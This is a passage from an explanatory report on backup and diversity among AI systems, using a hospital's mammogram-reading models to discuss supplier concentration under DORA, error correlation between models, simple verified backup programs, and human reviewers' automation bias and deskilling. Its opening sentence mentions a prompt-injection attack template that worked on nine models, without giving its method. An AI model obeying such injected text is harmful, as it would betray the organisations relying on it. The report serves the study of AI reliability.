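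A safety finding could spread in a similar way. In the prompt-injection contest described above, one attack template worked on nine models. If a regulator decided that such a weakness made one of them unfit to handle patients' records, the same reasoning would apply to the other eight. The hospital could therefore lose A and B together because they have similar flaws, even if neither has made a mistake there. Its scans would then go unread, even if the regulator was right to act.

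### Oversight of critical suppliers

Financial regulators have gone furthest in treating shared technology suppliers as a danger to a whole industry. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) lets the European Union's three financial supervisory authorities name technology companies as critical and oversee them directly. The authorities published their first list in November 2025.

The European Supervisory Authorities drew up their list of critical technology providers from registers in which financial firms record their technology contracts, then assessed how much the industry depended on each provider and how easily firms could replace it, according to Mondo Visione's *The European Supervisory Authorities Designate Critical ICT Third-Party Providers* (2025). The registers let supervisors see many firms' dependencies at once, which no single customer can do. A hospital that uses two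 AI systems can ask each system's provider about its suppliers, but it has to rely on what each chooses to disclose.

The DORA list of critical ICT providers has 19 companies, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft and the data centre operator Equinix (Mondaq, *ESAs Publish First List Of Critical ICT Third-party Providers Under DORA*). It therefore covers some of the infrastructure that AI models run on, but no company that mainly builds them. SpaceXAI, whose Memphis centre failed in September, is not on it either.

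In a statement on 31 July 2026, the supervisors set out how they expect financial firms to manage the cyber risks of the most advanced AI models. They warned that attackers could use such models against shared infrastructure and single points of failure, and that disruption lasting several days or hitting many institutions at once could harm the wider economy, as Cyprus Mail's *EU watchdogs urge tougher AI cyber risk controls for financial sector* (2026) reported. The statement put no new legal duties on AI providers, according to Mondaq's *Frontier AI And DORA*. Banks are supposed to use contracts to get what they need, including continuity plans, rules on subcontractors and the right to move their data elsewhere.

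On 2 December 2026, Marc Andries, who directs the supervisors' joint oversight, told Reuters that AI companies were likely to meet the criteria for the critical list in future, but he gave no timetable. He said the companies were interested in joining. Patricia Dunne of Ireland's central bank expected an AI firm on the list "sooner rather than later", according to the Reuters report published by CNA, *AI companies will likely come under EU financial supervision, regulators say*. The comments followed long outages at Google Cloud in October and Microsoft in November.

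A supervisor who assesses AI providers one at a time could conclude that none is critical, even though the group is. Claude, ChatGPT and Grok each look easy to replace because the other two can do similar work, but on 3 September all three had problems at the same time.

Under DORA, supervisors can inspect critical suppliers, make recommendations and require plans to correct problems. If a supplier seriously and persistently fails to comply, national authorities can make financial firms suspend or end their use of it. That power might prevent a disaster, but it could also send every bank that uses the supplier to the remaining providers at once, unless the authorities gave them time to move gradually. DORA applies to finance, so it doesn't protect hospitals directly, but they would benefit from any improvement in the cloud companies they share with banks.

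### Running a model on the hospital's own machines

The developers of open-weight models publish the weights, so anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy. If the hospital runs such a model on its own servers, an outage at a cloud company need not affect it. Other organisations can't overload those servers, and the developer can't switch the copy off. This protects against unavailability much better than another rented service would.

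However, the hospital has to keep the copy on its own premises. Many providers rent out access to open-weight models from the same clouds that host A and B, so a hospital that uses one of these services still depends on those clouds. Even a local copy needs electricity, a working hospital network and chips that the hospital has already bought. A cyberattack on the hospital itself might disable the copy along with everything else.

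The best open-weight models still score below the best rented ones on general tests. That may not matter for a few hours of routine work, but a model that is slightly worse on average can be much worse on the task the hospital needs. The hospital could rely on it only if it read the hospital's scans well enough. Running the model in-house also doesn't make its errors different from A's, especially if its developer distilled it from A.

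Even if the hospital has the model's weights on its own servers, a ban might make using them illegal, and a newly discovered flaw might make using them unsafe. The provider would normally correct the flaw in a rented model, but a hospital running its own copy would have to find the correction, install it and test the result.

Cost limits the idea as well. To replace A completely, the hospital would need enough servers for its busiest hour. It could instead buy enough for urgent scans only and let routine ones wait, which may be sensible when most outages last a few hours. Giving the local model some of the ordinary work would help show that it still functions. But the hospital would also need technicians who practise restarting it without help from a remote AI service.

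## Can diversity among AI systems be engineered on purpose?

A hospital that runs its own copy of an open-weight model has some protection against outages, but the copy may still misread the same scans as model A. To get a backup that makes different errors, the hospital can wait for the market to produce one, or someone can deliberately build or select one.

Diversity among AI systems seems unlikely to arise on its own. Kim and colleagues concluded that models' errors are becoming more alike as the models improve, although nobody planned this. Yet Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026) point out in *Monoculture Robust Learning* that many equally accurate models for the same task can give different predictions about the same person. Diversity is therefore possible in principle, but they say that ordinary training often fails to produce it unless developers aim for it.

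### When disagreement helps

Krogh and Vedelsby (1994), in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*, worked out how much disagreement helps when a group averages its members' estimates:

group's error = members' mean error − disagreement

Error here means the squared difference between an estimate and the truth, and disagreement means the average squared difference between the members' estimates and the group's average. To derive the formula, we split each member's difference from the truth into the group average's difference from the truth plus the member's difference from that average. When we square these sums and average them across members, the cross terms cancel because the members' differences from their average add up to zero.

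Suppose a tumour is 20 mm wide, model A measures it as 23 mm, and the hospital averages A's measurement with B's.

| B's measurement | Average of A and B | Members' mean error | Disagreement | Group's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 mm | 22 mm | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| 19 mm | 21 mm | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 15 mm | 19 mm | 17 | 16 | 1 |
| 13 mm | 18 mm | 29 | 25 | 4 |

B's estimate is equally accurate at 21 mm and 19 mm, but at 19 mm its error cancels part of A's. At 15 mm B is much less accurate. Disagreement and mean error are both 12 higher than at 19 mm, so the group gains nothing. At 13 mm the group does worse than at 15 mm.

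Random mistakes always add more error than disagreement. If a developer adds independent random noise with variance v to both models' estimates, the mean error rises by v and disagreement by only v/2, so on average the group's error grows by v/2.

Other ways of making members differ may help the group more than they hurt its individual members. Krogh and Vedelsby expected networks trained on fewer examples to be somewhat less accurate, but conjectured that their disagreement could rise by more than their mean error. They tested this by training five small networks, withholding a different 40 of the 200 training examples from each. The group did as well as when every network saw all 200. In other versions of the experiment, withholding examples sometimes helped and sometimes hurt.

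A similar formula holds for answers that are simply right or wrong. Donghwan Kim (2026), in *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?*, gives it for pairs of language models:

rate at which both fail = mean error rate − ½ × rate at which exactly one fails

In the hospital example, each model misreads about 600 scans in 100,000 and exactly one is wrong on about 700, so both are wrong on about 250 (600 minus half of 700). Suppose B's provider changes it so that it misreads another 1,000 scans, all of which A reads correctly. The mean number of errors and half the number of disagreements both rise by 500, so the models still fail together on about 250 scans. They look far more diverse, but the hospital has gained only 1,000 more disagreements to settle.

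That change would raise the score on some measures of diversity. Kim tested five of them on 31,900 groups of two to four models drawn from a pool of 30. One measure, the share of questions that at least one model in a pair gets wrong, had a correlation of 0.99 with the models' average error rate. A hospital that used it to find a diverse pair would mostly pick weak models. Once Kim allowed for accuracy, groups with fewer shared errors gained more from voting, but the effect was modest. Groups of three beat their best member in only 10% of cases, or 19% if the buyer had to pick the best member using a separate set of questions.

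### What each change does

*No One Representation to Rule Them All* (Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk, 2021) compared ways to make image-recognition models differ. It paired a standard network with others of similar accuracy and counted the images that exactly one of the two got right. Repeating the same training with different random numbers produced the fewest such images. Changing the training settings produced more, and the number rose further with changes to the network's design, then its training objective, and then its training data.

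The most different pair of models was much more accurate combined than either model was alone. One, a network trained on labelled photographs, was right on 76.5% of test images. The other, ALIGN, had learned to match web images to their captions and was right on 75.5%. Averaging their outputs raised accuracy to 83.4%. The study also found that a caption-trained model did better on human-made objects, while the standard network did better on nature. When only one model was right, it tended to be the more confident one, so averaging often gave the correct answer without a separate judge.

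The evidence for this ranking is limited. ALIGN differed from the standard network in both its data and its objective, so its result can't show which mattered more, and only two models differed in objective alone. The networks also got about a quarter of the images wrong, which left far more room for improvement than there is for a pair of scan readers with an error rate of 0.6%. A single stronger model in the same study, CLIP-L, was right on 85.1% of the images, more than the pair of networks achieved.

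*Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles* (Abe, Buchanan and colleagues, 2023) found the same trade-off in over 1,000 groups drawn from 304 networks. Mixing designs helped slightly, but using stronger networks helped much more, even though they disagreed less. A hospital with a fixed budget may therefore reduce its errors more by buying a better A than by buying a different B, although a better A won't help during an outage.

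The evidence on design is weaker for language models. The older RoBERTa model made unusually distinct errors, but it differed in its training as well as its design, so either could be the cause. Superficial changes may not help much, since Bishop reports that in conventional software, the choice of programming language had little bearing on which faults separately written programs shared. Giving teams different specifications can reduce shared faults that come from the specification, but those specifications may not describe the same task.

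Giving each system different sources of information is promising, but researchers have hardly tested it. Manrique and colleagues concluded from their Colombian law test that reliability has to come from better models or from grounding, which means giving a model relevant documents to answer from. They did not test whether models with different documents make different mistakes. If A and B search the same database, an error in it can mislead both. The hospital could instead let A read the mammogram and B an ultrasound image of the same patient. B might then find a tumour that does not show on the mammogram, but the hospital would have to pay for a second examination.

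The easiest option is to choose among models that already exist. Fortuna and Bertalanič found that errors had a correlation of 0.91 between two answers from the same model and 0.59 between answers from two different models. *When Agents Disagree* (2026) reports that models from different families are substantially less correlated than models from the same family, although the benefit depends on having a good way to select among their answers. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) proposes estimating how strongly each pair's errors are correlated and choosing a group on that basis rather than on accuracy alone. This approach worked best in the coding experiments, where one pair of models captured far more of the possible gain than most pairs did.

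Some joint failures would remain after all these changes. Bishop describes programs that check several conditions and raise an alarm if any of them is true. An error in one condition affects the result only when all the others are false, which happens on the same inputs for every program. If the others are all false on a tenth of inputs, two programs whose internal errors are independent still fail together ten times as often as expected from their visible failure rates. Knight and Leveson's missile task contained many steps of this kind, so Bishop thinks it may have been something of a worst case.

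### Training models to disagree

Developers can also reward models for disagreeing with each other during training. Abe and colleagues tested this on nearly 600 groups of neural networks, using four methods. Groups of small networks improved, but groups of large ones consistently got worse. Penalising disagreement among large networks did no harm and sometimes helped.

They attribute the difference between large and small networks to how often each is wrong. A large network is confidently right on most cases, so making two of them disagree on those cases means moving at least one away from the right answer. Small networks make more mistakes, so there are more wrong answers that a reward for disagreement can change. Scan readers that are right 99.4% of the time resemble the large networks.

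Newer work on language models has mostly failed to overcome this problem. In *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, Yunis (2026) tried rewarding models for making different predictions and giving extra weight to selected words in the training text. Neither method did significantly better on unfamiliar text than a group of ordinary models trained from different random starts. A third method, which pushes models to represent their inputs differently, clearly helped in a test with images, but Yunis found no version that helped with language.

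*Co-RL* (2026) reports a more encouraging result from training pairs of small models together without an answer key. The most diverse version averaged 49.8% accuracy on seven tests, compared with 47.9% for a method in which a model learns from its own most common answer. Across twelve runs, pairs that agreed less tended to gain more. But part of this diversity existed before training, when exactly one model was right on 29–31% of problems in pairs from different families, compared with 19–25% in pairs of identical models. The accuracy gain also doesn't show how often both models still failed together.

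### Several models from one dataset

Developers often have only one good dataset for a task, such as a national archive of mammograms. Cohen and colleagues asked whether developers could train several models on one dataset so that the models rarely all fail on the same case. They answered with mathematical proofs, not an experiment, and the answer depends on why a model fails.

Some failures come from gaps in the training data. Suppose one scan in 10,000 shows a rare type of tumour that a model can recognise only if it has seen an example. A random dataset of 10,000 scans has a 37% chance of containing none, and every model trained on it would then miss that type, however many models there were. Reducing the chance to 1% takes about 46,000 scans, and reducing it to 0.1% takes about 69,000. Cohen and colleagues prove that in the worst case no training method avoids the need for this extra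 data.

Dividing the scans between two models doesn't avoid this problem either. If A and B are each trained on a separate 10,000 scans, the chance that neither set includes the rare tumour is 0.37 × 0.37, or about 14%, the same as for a pooled set of 20,000. The risk falls because there is more data, so separate datasets help only if they add scans that a single dataset would not have contained.

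Other failures come from random choices during training, such as a network's starting numbers. Training again with new random choices can then correct the mistake, even on the same data. Cohen and colleagues prove this for methods that are nearly replicable, meaning that with the same random choices, a model trained on a different sample would usually give the same prediction for a given case. If one training run gets a case wrong with probability q (below one half), and the prediction changes between samples with probability ρ, the chance that k runs all get it wrong is at most

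(2q + √ρ)^k

for all but an unlucky fraction √ρ of datasets. With q at 5% and ρ at 1%, the limit is 4% for two models and 0.8% for three. Two models trained on separate datasets would both fail only 0.25% of the time. Replicable methods also need far more data than ordinary ones, so Cohen and colleagues recommend separate datasets unless a developer needs replicability for another reason.

They also consider a developer who has to divide a fixed amount of data. Two models trained on separate halves can have a lower guaranteed rate of joint failure than one model trained on everything and used twice. In earlier studies cited by Abe and colleagues, groups of neural networks were usually less accurate when each network trained on a different sample of the data. Both results can hold because weaker models can fail together less often and still give a less accurate average. The proof about joint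 failure assumes that the task has yes-or-no answers and that some rule the models could learn gets every case right, which is doubtful for mammograms.

Cohen and colleagues conclude that, on hard cases, running several models "provides false security unless backed by genuinely independent data streams". For the hospital, such a stream could be scans from another country.

### Backups that are not AI models

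A backup can also work in a completely different way from the system it protects, as people, simple programs and mathematical proofs do. Ghanem prefers such checkers to AI models wherever they exist. For example, engineers have proved that the seL4 operating system kernel meets its specification. But the proof relies on assumptions about the hardware and the compiler, and it can't show that the specification itself is correct.

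For a narrow enough task, though, a simple backup allows a much stronger argument than a second AI model does. Bev Littlewood and John Rushby set it out in 2012, in *Reasoning about the Reliability of Diverse Two-Channel Systems in which One Channel is "Possibly Perfect"*. Suppose A is a complex system that sometimes fails, and S is a program so simple that it may contain no faults at all. If S has no faults, it never fails, so both can fail together only if S has one. S either has a fault or doesn't before any case arrives, which makes A no more or less likely to fail on that case. Even if a faulty S failed every time A did, therefore,

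P(both fail) ≤ P(A fails) × P(S contains any fault)

If A fails on 0.6% of cases and engineers put the chance of any fault in S at 10%, both fail on at most 0.06% of cases, about a quarter of the rate for models A and B. This calculation multiplies A's failure rate by the chance that S has a fault, not by how often S fails, so it doesn't rely on the assumption of independence that Knight and Leveson disproved. If S has no faults, it handles every case correctly, including those that are hard for A.

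The argument has demanding conditions:

- S has to be able to make the situation safe by itself in every case where A might fail.
- Engineers need good grounds for their estimate that S has no faults, which usually requires a very simple program and a thorough analysis.
- The reasons for doubting A and S have to be separate. If both might rest on the same mistaken requirement, Littlewood and Rushby add an allowance for that. A 0.1% chance of a mistake that makes both fail every time would raise the limit in the example from 0.06% to about 0.16%.
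- S may also step in when nothing is wrong, and its designers have to calculate that risk separately.

No simple program can read a mammogram, so the hospital can't use this argument for its scans. But it could use the argument for an AI system that recommends drug doses. A short program could block any dose above the maximum for the patient's weight, and engineers could check every line of it. The program would protect patients from overdoses but not from the wrong drug. It would also work only if a blocked prescription could safely wait for someone who understands it to decide what to do.

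### Who would pay for a different model?

A hospital that buys model B as its own backup gets most of the benefit. The incentive to buy is weaker when the benefit goes to other institutions. Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan modelled this problem in *Algorithmic monoculture and social welfare* (2021).

In their model, two firms hire in turn from the same group of candidates. Each can rank the candidates with a shared algorithm or with its own evaluator, who is less accurate but makes independent mistakes. If both use the algorithm, the second firm has to choose from the candidates left on the same flawed ranking. For some levels of accuracy, each firm does better with the algorithm whatever the other does, but together they would hire better candidates if both used their own evaluators.

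In a small version of the model, three candidates are worth 2, 1 and 0 to either firm, the firms hire in random order, and ranking errors follow a standard formula called the Mallows model. Each firm's own evaluator ranks the best candidate first 57% of the time, and the algorithm does so 60% of the time. Both firms choose the algorithm and hire people worth 2.474 in total on average, less than the 2.483 they would have averaged with their own evaluators.

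The loss is only about 0.4%, and a loss like this occurs only when the algorithm ranks the best candidate first between about 59% and 60.5% of the time. Below that range, one firm would do better to keep its evaluator. Above it, the firms would do better in total by sharing the algorithm. But the example leaves out outages and attacks, which could greatly increase the loss from a shared system.

A similar problem could arise between hospitals. Suppose B is slightly less accurate than A, so every hospital chooses A. A patient who goes to another hospital for a second opinion then gets the same reading. A hospital that switched to B would make a few more mistakes with its own patients, while much of the benefit would go to other hospitals' patients. B's provider might also struggle to stay in business on fees from customers who only want a backup.

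Raghavan and the philosopher Brian Hedden later examined the wider case against monoculture in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) and found it weaker than critics suppose. The most common objection is that if every firm uses the same algorithm, a person it rejects would be shut out everywhere. They reply that if the number of jobs is fixed, the same number of people end up without one, whichever algorithms the firms use. For example, if two firms each hire one of three equally placed candidates, each candidate has a one-in-three chance of getting no job, whether the firms share a random ranking or use separate ones. A single algorithm may also make discrimination easier to find and correct.

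This reply doesn't apply to scans. Someone else always gets the job when a candidate is rejected, but models that all miss a tumour don't find another one in its place. Hedden and Raghavan accept that if firms instead hire everyone above a fixed score, a candidate is more likely to be hired when the firms use different algorithms. Reading scans is closer to this case, because a model can report any number of tumours.

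They take more seriously the objection that several equally good algorithms provide more information than one. They answer that the algorithms could be combined into a single system for everyone to use. This system can do at least as well as separate algorithms and often better, though they doubt whether it is feasible in practice. It would also give hospitals one more shared service that could go down, so it addresses the objection about information better than the worry about backup.

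### What a buyer could demand

A buyer could easily satisfy a procurement rule that requires two suppliers without getting much diversity. Ghanem makes this point about IEEE 1012, a standard for checking software, which defines independence as technical, managerial and financial separation. Two companies could meet all three conditions and still build on the same model. Some critics of monoculture have proposed a law to stop one company's algorithm from dominating an industry, but it would have the same weakness.

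A stricter rule could require each provider to disclose which model it started from, whether it trained on another model's outputs, and where its data came from. Ghanem suggests disclosing how much training data overlaps. These disclosures would help a hospital reject near-copies of A, but providers treat much of this information as a trade secret. Disclosure also wouldn't be enough to identify a good backup, because the known characteristics of a pair explained only part of the overlap that Kim and colleagues measured.

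The hospital would still have to measure how often B fails on the scans that A misreads. Ghanem wants users to repeat such measurements whenever a model changes. Measuring this rate is more practical than proving that joint failures are extremely rare, because the hospital can reuse old scans with known outcomes. An archive of 50,000 would include about 300 that A misreads. If B fails on 42% of those, the estimate is accurate to within about 6 percentage points. The hospital could detect a large change after an update to B by rerunning only those 300 scans, but after an update to A it would have to run all 50,000 through A, since A would now misread different ones.

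These tests work only if the contracts require each provider to announce updates in advance and keep the old version available until the hospital has finished testing. The two providers should update at different times, or the hospital could lose both tested versions at once. The archive must also stay out of the models' training data, and the hospital has to keep adding recent scans so that the archive still represents current patients.

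A single hospital might not find all this worth the cost, but a national health service or a group of insurers could maintain the archive for hundreds of hospitals. A buyer of that size could also use B as the main model in some hospitals, which would keep its provider in business and its connections working. However, if B were less accurate than A, patients at those hospitals would be exposed to more errors so that the other hospitals could have a backup.

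## Do people make different mistakes from AI systems, and does the difference last?

A hospital that cannot find a model with different errors from A's can still use its radiologists to check A. To protect patients from A's errors, the radiologists have to correctly read scans that A misreads, but they can be less accurate than A overall and share mistakes with one another. In the hospital example, any radiologist who misreads fewer than 42% of the scans that A misreads is a better check on A than model B.

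Most studies of people and AI report only which is more accurate, or whether people do better with AI help. A few also show how well people do on the cases an AI system gets wrong.

### How often people are right when an AI system is wrong

*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes a small experiment that is the closest match to the hospital. Ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without prompts from an AI system. On the cases that the AI system missed, readers without prompts found a median of 71% of the cancers and missed 29%. They would therefore be a better check than model B, although B's 42% is an invented figure. The experiment had only ten readers, and the researchers deliberately included many AI errors. A test can also include only cancers that somebody eventually found, which may make human readers look better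 than they are.

*Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025) provides much more data on a different task. It used 2,133 written case descriptions from an online platform where physicians had already entered 40,762 diagnoses. Five language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, each listed the five most probable diagnoses for every case. The best model left the correct diagnosis off its list in 34% of cases, the weakest model in 54%, and the average physician in 49%.

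When a model missed the diagnosis, a single physician named it 30–38% of the time, depending on the model, and a group of five physicians did so 55–65% of the time. The table shows these results as failure rates.

| Human backup | Fails on all cases | Fails when the weakest model fails | Fails when the best model fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| One physician | 49% | 62% | 70% |
| Five physicians combined | 22% | 35% | 45% |

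Physicians do clearly worse on the cases that the models get wrong. If physicians and models failed independently, the three figures in each row would be the same. The actual figures imply an error correlation of about 0.3 between one physician and either model. Even so, five physicians together found more than half of the diagnoses that the best model missed.

Two models were more likely to give the same wrong diagnosis than a model and a physician were. A physician is therefore more likely than another model to expose a model's error by disagreeing with it. Mixed groups also did better than groups of only models or only physicians. All five models combined outperformed 85% of physicians, and adding one physician's diagnoses improved the results further. A group of physicians gained more from adding one of the two best models than from adding another physician.

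The comparison is somewhat unfair to the physicians, who could enter only one diagnosis while the models always listed five. But the platform chose cases partly for their teaching value, and Zöller and colleagues expect smaller gains in ordinary practice. The models are also several generations old. A physician supplied the missing diagnosis in about 21% of all cases when paired with the weakest model, but in only 10% when paired with the best. People probably have even less to correct in today's models.

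Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, found a similar overlap in simpler judgements. They reanalysed ten datasets in which people and AI systems answered the same yes-or-no questions, such as whether a skin lesion was cancerous or a video was fake. When one person disagreed with the AI system, they checked how a second person had judged the same case without seeing the AI system's answer. The second person was right 71% of the time when the AI system was right and the first person wrong, but only 47% of the time when the AI system was wrong and the first person right.

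The second person did worse on the cases that the first person got right. If human errors were unrelated to AI errors, the second person should have done better on those cases, so the AI systems' errors must have been concentrated in cases that people also find hard. However, most of the 1,229 participants were not experts, and a trained radiologist might do better than chance on such cases.

### A person and a machine in breast screening

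MASAI, the largest trial of a human-AI pair, randomly assigned 105,934 Swedish women to have their mammograms read either by two radiologists, as is standard, or with AI support. According to Sánchez, AI-supported reading found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard reading, and cut the reading work by 44%. A radiologist remained responsible for the final decision.

Cancers that appear between screening rounds are a rough measure of joint failures, because either every reader missed them or they grew quickly. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without, a difference that could be due to chance. On this measure, the mixed arrangement was at least as safe as two people. The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer or how many of the extra cancers would never have caused harm.

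MASAI supports using AI as a second channel alongside a radiologist, but it doesn't show whether a second AI system could then replace the radiologist. Testing this would require a third group of women whose scans are read by two AI systems without a radiologist, and no published trial appears to have included such a group.

### When people make the result worse

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone but worse than whichever did better alone. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) puts that loss at 0.23 standard deviations. When people were better than the AI system, the combination beat both by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI system was better, adding a person made the result worse by 0.54.

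The average also combines results that differ by task and period. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports that combinations lost accuracy when making decisions but gained when creating content, and that studies from 2022 and 2023 showed no overall effect. But *AutoAnalysis* (2026), a larger follow-up, again found a loss. Across 171 results, the combination scored 0.35 standard deviations below the better of the two.

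Letting a person make the final decision can lower accuracy. In one trial, Goh and colleagues gave 50 physicians six difficult written cases. Sánchez reports a median score of 74% for physicians using ordinary references, 76% for those who could also consult GPT-4, and 92% for GPT-4 alone. On these cases, a hospital that let physicians decide how to use GPT-4's answers would have scored 16 points lower than one that simply accepted them.

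These results are bad news for human oversight, but they don't show that people and AI systems make the same mistakes. In such experiments, people usually see the AI system's answer and decide whether to accept it, so the outcome depends on how well they can tell good advice from bad, which they do poorly. In the data that Berger and colleagues analysed, people who disagreed with a correct AI answer switched to it only 34% of the time. A physician might well know things that GPT-4 doesn't and still lower the score by rejecting its good advice.

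The benchmark is also demanding, because it uses whichever turned out to be better, the person or the AI system. The higher of two uncertain averages tends to be slightly too high, and a hospital choosing in advance would not always pick the better one.

The lesson for a backup is mainly about how to organise the work. A radiologist who can overrule an excellent model at will may do more harm than good, as in the worked example of the judge who always sided with the radiologist. None of this applies during an outage, when there is no AI answer to overrule.

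### Don't people share the same blind spots?

Human experts learn from the same textbooks and copy each other's habits, and language models learned from what people wrote. Knight and Leveson's students, who worked without AI, made the same mistakes as one another. One could therefore argue that a person is just another channel with the same training data.

Spiro found some support for this in a third study of forecasts. He sorted questions from the forecasting site Metaculus into five subjects and calculated how much people and models overestimated the chance of events in each. The pattern of human bias from before ChatGPT existed had a correlation of 0.87 with the models' pattern across subjects. In technology, both overestimated by 25 percentage points. Spiro concludes that the models inherited human biases from their training data. But with only five subjects, the correlation could be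 a coincidence, and the patterns were not identical. In health, the models overestimated by 12 points, while people underestimated by about 2.

People can share a model's general tendencies and still be right about many of the cases it gets wrong. On Metaculus, the crowd's forecasts had a mean squared error of 0.084, about half the best model's 0.161. But this result is for a crowd rather than individual people, and its members could follow the news, while the models had only the question and some background.

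Ghanem accepts that people share blind spots, but argues that the case for human review depends on the covariance between one particular reviewer's errors and one particular AI system's errors, not on people being independent of one another. He expects this covariance to be lower than the covariance between the errors of two AI systems, because people learn by a different process, from different experience and with different aims.

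His evidence comes from attacks that use altered images to fool image-recognition models. Images that reliably fool the models affect people only when they have very little time to look, and much less strongly even then. This shows that people and models process images differently, but attackers design these images to exploit a model's peculiarities. A faint tumour in an ordinary scan may be hard for both people and models to detect.

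The results from written diagnosis are more relevant, and they fit Ghanem's narrower claim. Physicians' errors overlapped with the models', but two models were more likely to share a wrong diagnosis than a physician and a model were. Ghanem proposes that each organisation measure the overlap by dividing a reviewer's miss rate on the AI system's errors by their miss rate on errors from another source. A ratio of 1 means the reviewer's errors are independent of the AI system's. For the single physician and the best model in the table, a similar calculation gives 70/49, or about 1.4. A hospital could calculate this ratio for each of its radiologists, and might find that some are much better backups than others.

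### Seeing the machine's answer first

On their own, the readers missed 29% of the cancers that the AI system missed. When they could see its prompts, they missed 61%, which made them a worse check than model B instead of a better one. The AI system had marked nothing in these cases, and the readers seem to have treated the absence of a mark as reassurance.

This is an example of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer without checking it adequately. In the best-known experiment on mammograms, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) told 27 radiologists that a new AI system was suggesting a rating for each scan, but the researchers had written the ratings themselves. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

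| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 80% | 20% |
| Moderate | 81% | 25% |
| High | 82% | 46% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists failed on more than half of the scans with wrong suggestions. Sánchez warns against applying these figures to real clinics, because the suggestions were wrong far more often than those of any system in use and no patient's health was at stake. The frequent errors might have made the radiologists more suspicious than they would be at work, and the lack of consequences might have made them less careful.

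People respond to human advice in a similar way. Sánchez cites an experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy about equally whether they thought it came from an AI system or a human expert. A hospital may therefore also lose much of the benefit of a second opinion if the second radiologist sees the first one's report before forming an opinion.

Warning people about the problem doesn't reliably prevent it. In another trial that Sánchez reviews, 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on AI. Those who received deliberately wrong suggestions in three of six cases still reasoned less accurately than those who received unaltered suggestions. The trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the course reduced the effect.

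A better AI system may make the problem worse. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* cites an experiment in which recruiters with a high-quality AI system read résumés less carefully, and did worse, than recruiters with a deliberately imperfect one. If radiologists respond the same way, every improvement in A will leave them fewer errors to catch but also make them less likely to catch those that remain.

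### Learning from AI

People could also pick up an AI system's mistakes and repeat them when they work alone. Spiro looked for this in 179 Metaculus questions that were open before and after ChatGPT launched in November 2022. For each question, he compared the crowd's last forecast before November 2022 with its first forecast after 1 February 2023.

The crowd's forecasts did tend to move towards the models' forecasts, with a correlation of 0.20. But events also push forecasts towards the truth, and the models' forecasts may simply have been in the same direction. Spiro separated the two effects with a regression:

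change in forecast = constant + b₁ × (outcome − old forecast) + b₂ × (models' forecast − old forecast)

He estimated b₁ at 0.061 and b₂ at 0.023, meaning the crowd moved about 6% of the way to the outcome and another 2% of the way to the models' forecasts. The 95% confidence interval for b₂ runs from −0.027 to 0.073, so the models' true effect could be zero or as large as the estimated effect of the outcome.

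Spiro's test would have detected an effect of the estimated size only 23% of the time. Metaculus forecasters are unusually skilled, and because the site reports a median, a few people who copied an AI system would hardly change it. Spiro also measured movement towards the forecasts of three models that weren't available in early 2023, so anyone who consulted AI at the time would have seen an earlier model's answers. The result is reassuring about one group of experts in the first months after ChatGPT's launch, but it is little evidence about people who have now used AI for years.

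Learning from AI can also make people better without making them more alike. *Tool and Trainer?* (2025) tested people on cancer diagnosis and scored how much their errors coincided. The score was 47 for people who never had AI help, 41 for people who had it only in training and 26 for people who had it only during the test. People who had AI help only in training also found slightly more cancers than people who had it only during the test (75% compared with 71%).

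This is evidence against the fear that AI leads everyone to make the same mistakes. But it compares people with each other, and a backup needs to make different mistakes from the AI system. Radiologists who train with A could become more accurate and still miss the tumours that A never marks.

### Losing practice

The most widely cited evidence of lost skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a physician searches the bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancer. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced physicians at four Polish centres that had introduced an AI system to mark possible growths. They compared procedures done without the system in the three months before and the three months after its introduction. Physicians found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 procedures before and 22.4% of 648 after.

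That is a large fall in a measure that matters to patients. But the study did not randomly assign anyone to use AI, and Sánchez notes that seasonal changes or a different mix of patients could explain part of the fall. Three months is also too short to show whether the loss lasts.

A Norwegian trial found no such loss (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*). It followed 13 physicians through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again, and measured how often they found a growth of at least 5 mm.

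| Physicians | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Less experienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group had changed significantly between the first phase and the last, after adjustment for differences between patients. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the two studies' results differ because they measured physicians at different times. The Polish physicians were still using AI in other procedures when their unaided detection fell, whereas the Norwegian physicians had stopped using it. The loss might therefore be a habit that fades once physicians stop using AI.

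That would be encouraging for outages lasting months, but much less so for one lasting an afternoon, because the physicians would still have the habit when it began. The Norwegian results also don't rule out a real loss. For the experienced physicians, the confidence interval includes a fall from about 28% to 23%, almost as large as the one in Poland. AI hadn't helped this group, so they may never have relied on it. Three of the less experienced physicians did 25 or fewer procedures in the last phase, and the whole group had gained more than a year of experience since the first phase.

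Neither study tests the proposal's conditions, under which people could stop doing the task altogether for years and newcomers might never learn it. There is some evidence that AI can help newcomers learn. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) report in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* that AI-assisted training improved trainees' later colonoscopies. But they studied only six physicians, all of whom went on to do colonoscopies themselves.

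### Judging before seeing the machine's answer
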